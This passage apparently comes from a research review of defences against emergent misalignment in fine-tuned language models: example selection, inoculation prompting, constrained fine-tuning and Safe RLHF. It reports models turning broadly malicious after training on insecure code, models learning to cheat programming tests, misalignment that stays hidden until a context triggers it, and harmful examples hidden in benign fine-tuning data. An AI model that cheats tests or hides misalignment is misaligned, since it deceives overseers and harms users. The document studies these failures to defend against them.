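Their best version selects the examples. It measures the average loss per token of each candidate answer under the original model and under several deliberately misaligned ones, then ranks answers by

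$$\frac{\text{loss under misaligned models}-\text{loss under original model}}{\text{loss under original model}+\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. A high score means that a misaligned model finds the answer much harder to predict, so learning it should oppose the malicious character. Many of the top answers were refusals, which made the model incoherent on ordinary questions, so the researchers filtered those out. None of the misaligned models used for scoring had trained on the dataset under test.

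The results within coding, the subject the model was trained on, are less encouraging for someone trying to repair flawed demonstrations. Without a defence, 52% of the model's answers to new coding requests were misaligned. With selected good examples mixed in, the figure was 53%. Mixing in general examples therefore doesn't correct the fault, although it stops it from spreading to other subjects. The divergence penalty reduced the figure to 26%. Kaczér and colleagues count this drop as a disadvantage of the penalty, because they want customers to be able to teach a model narrow behaviour, but a developer whose data contained insecure code by accident would want the model to stop writing it.

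The effect of adding good examples also depends on which ones are chosen. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mixed ordinary chat data with bad medical, financial and sports data, and found at most a slight reduction in misalignment. Ordinary chat probably does little to steer the model away from a malicious character, since such a character could also produce it.

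### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting keeps the flawed answers in the training data but adds an instruction to the prompts that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. The instruction is removed when the model is used. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives a small demonstration in which every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model wrote in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was absent.

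Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. In cloning terms, the instruction is part of the state, and the model can learn to behave badly only in that state. This would also explain why training on insecure code did no harm when the user had asked for the code for teaching.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the idea to models that learn to cheat on programming tests. Their training prompts asked for code that passes the supplied tests but fails on other inputs. Across four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour with little loss of the wanted skill. It worked better with instructions that more strongly elicited the bad behaviour before training.

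In Kaczér and colleagues' comparison, telling the 7-billion-parameter model that it was an evil, malicious assistant removed only about a third to a half of the misalignment. This instruction worked better in a 32-billion-parameter model. The method adds no examples and didn't interfere with the algebra task, so it may still be worth using for larger models.

However, a behaviour tied to one prompt can return under a similar one. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found this in GPT-4.1 when the system prompt resembled the inoculation instruction. Adding examples of the model reporting on itself reduced the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. A test with ordinary prompts could therefore make inoculation look more successful than it is.

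### Constraints during fine-tuning

A few recent methods replace the fixed penalty with a constraint on safety. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) fine-tuned three open models on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful. They also kept 5,000 safe answers and measured how far the log-likelihood of each one dropped during training. They required that at most 5% of the safe answers drop by more than 0.1, because a limit on the average drop can hide serious failures. If 10 of 100 safe answers each drop by 0.9 and the rest don't drop at all, the average drop is only 0.09.

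Counting violations gives no useful gradient, so the algorithm uses a smoother substitute. With the paper's settings, the substitute for an answer with loss $\Delta$ is

$$\max\big(1+10(\Delta-0.1),\,0\big)=\max(10\Delta,\,0)$$

Its average must be at most 0.05, so the average loss must be at most 0.005, counting any gains as zero. This is still a limit on an average, but it is strict enough to guarantee the 5% condition on the safe answers it uses. At each update, the algorithm changes the fine-tuning direction only as much as the limit requires. Entesari and Fazlyab report that their method consistently outperformed existing defences.

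The benefit of a constraint can be modest. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) hid harmful examples in a set of mathematics problems. When harmful examples made up 5% of the data, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 51.5% of the time after plain fine-tuning and 36.4% after constrained fine-tuning, while mathematics accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.5%. Constraints may also fail to generalise beyond the examples that define them. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which constrains each safety example separately, switched to a dataset of 330,000 labelled answers after a smaller one generalised poorly.

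These constraints preserve the probability the model assigns to safe answers that someone has already written. Unlike a robot's collision penalty, they don't penalize the model for harm in answers it writes itself.

### Safe RLHF and the missing test

*Safe RLHF* (2023) does use such a cost. The method extends reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and a reward model learns their preferences. Safe RLHF asks people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. As *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains, the cost model $c$ learns from pairs of answers by minimising

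$$-\log\sigma\big(c(y_h)-c(y_s)\big)-\log\sigma\big(l_h\,c(y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(l_s\,c(y_s)\big)$$

Here $y_h$ is the more harmful answer, $y_s$ is the safer one, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Each label $l$ is 1 if people called the answer unsafe and −1 if they called it safe. The first term gives the more harmful answer a higher cost, and the other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. The language model then solves

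$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le d$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the model's answer, $r$ the learned reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before this stage. Training updates the model and the cost's multiplier in turn, while the divergence penalty keeps a fixed weight $\beta$.

The cost is zero until the last token, where the model receives the cost for the whole answer. The cost is sparse within an answer, but every answer ends with a positive or negative cost, so it doesn't count rare events. The budget limits the average cost and doesn't set a rate of harmful answers. For example, nine safe answers at −1 and one very harmful answer at 9 average zero, which satisfies a budget of zero. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a later method, HC-RLHF,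 replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee.

*BeaverTails* (2023) shows that Safe RLHF lowered the harm scores of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, on prompts designed to provoke harm. But the experiment scored harm with the same cost model that guided training, and it didn't vary the quality of the fine-tuning examples.

No published experiment appears to have fine-tuned a language model on known flawed examples and then tested whether the remedy from robotics, a learned cost with an adjustable multiplier, removes the damage. Constrained GRPO has worked on language models, but it was used to shorten mathematics answers without losing accuracy, not to repair damage from flawed examples.

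Emergent misalignment would make the transfer harder, because the harm appears outside the task the examples teach. A robot that practises hanging a wrench will sometimes dent the frame, and the cost can rise when it does. A language model that practises only on coding requests would never incur a cost for telling someone to rob a bank, so its practice prompts would have to cover many topics outside the flawed data.
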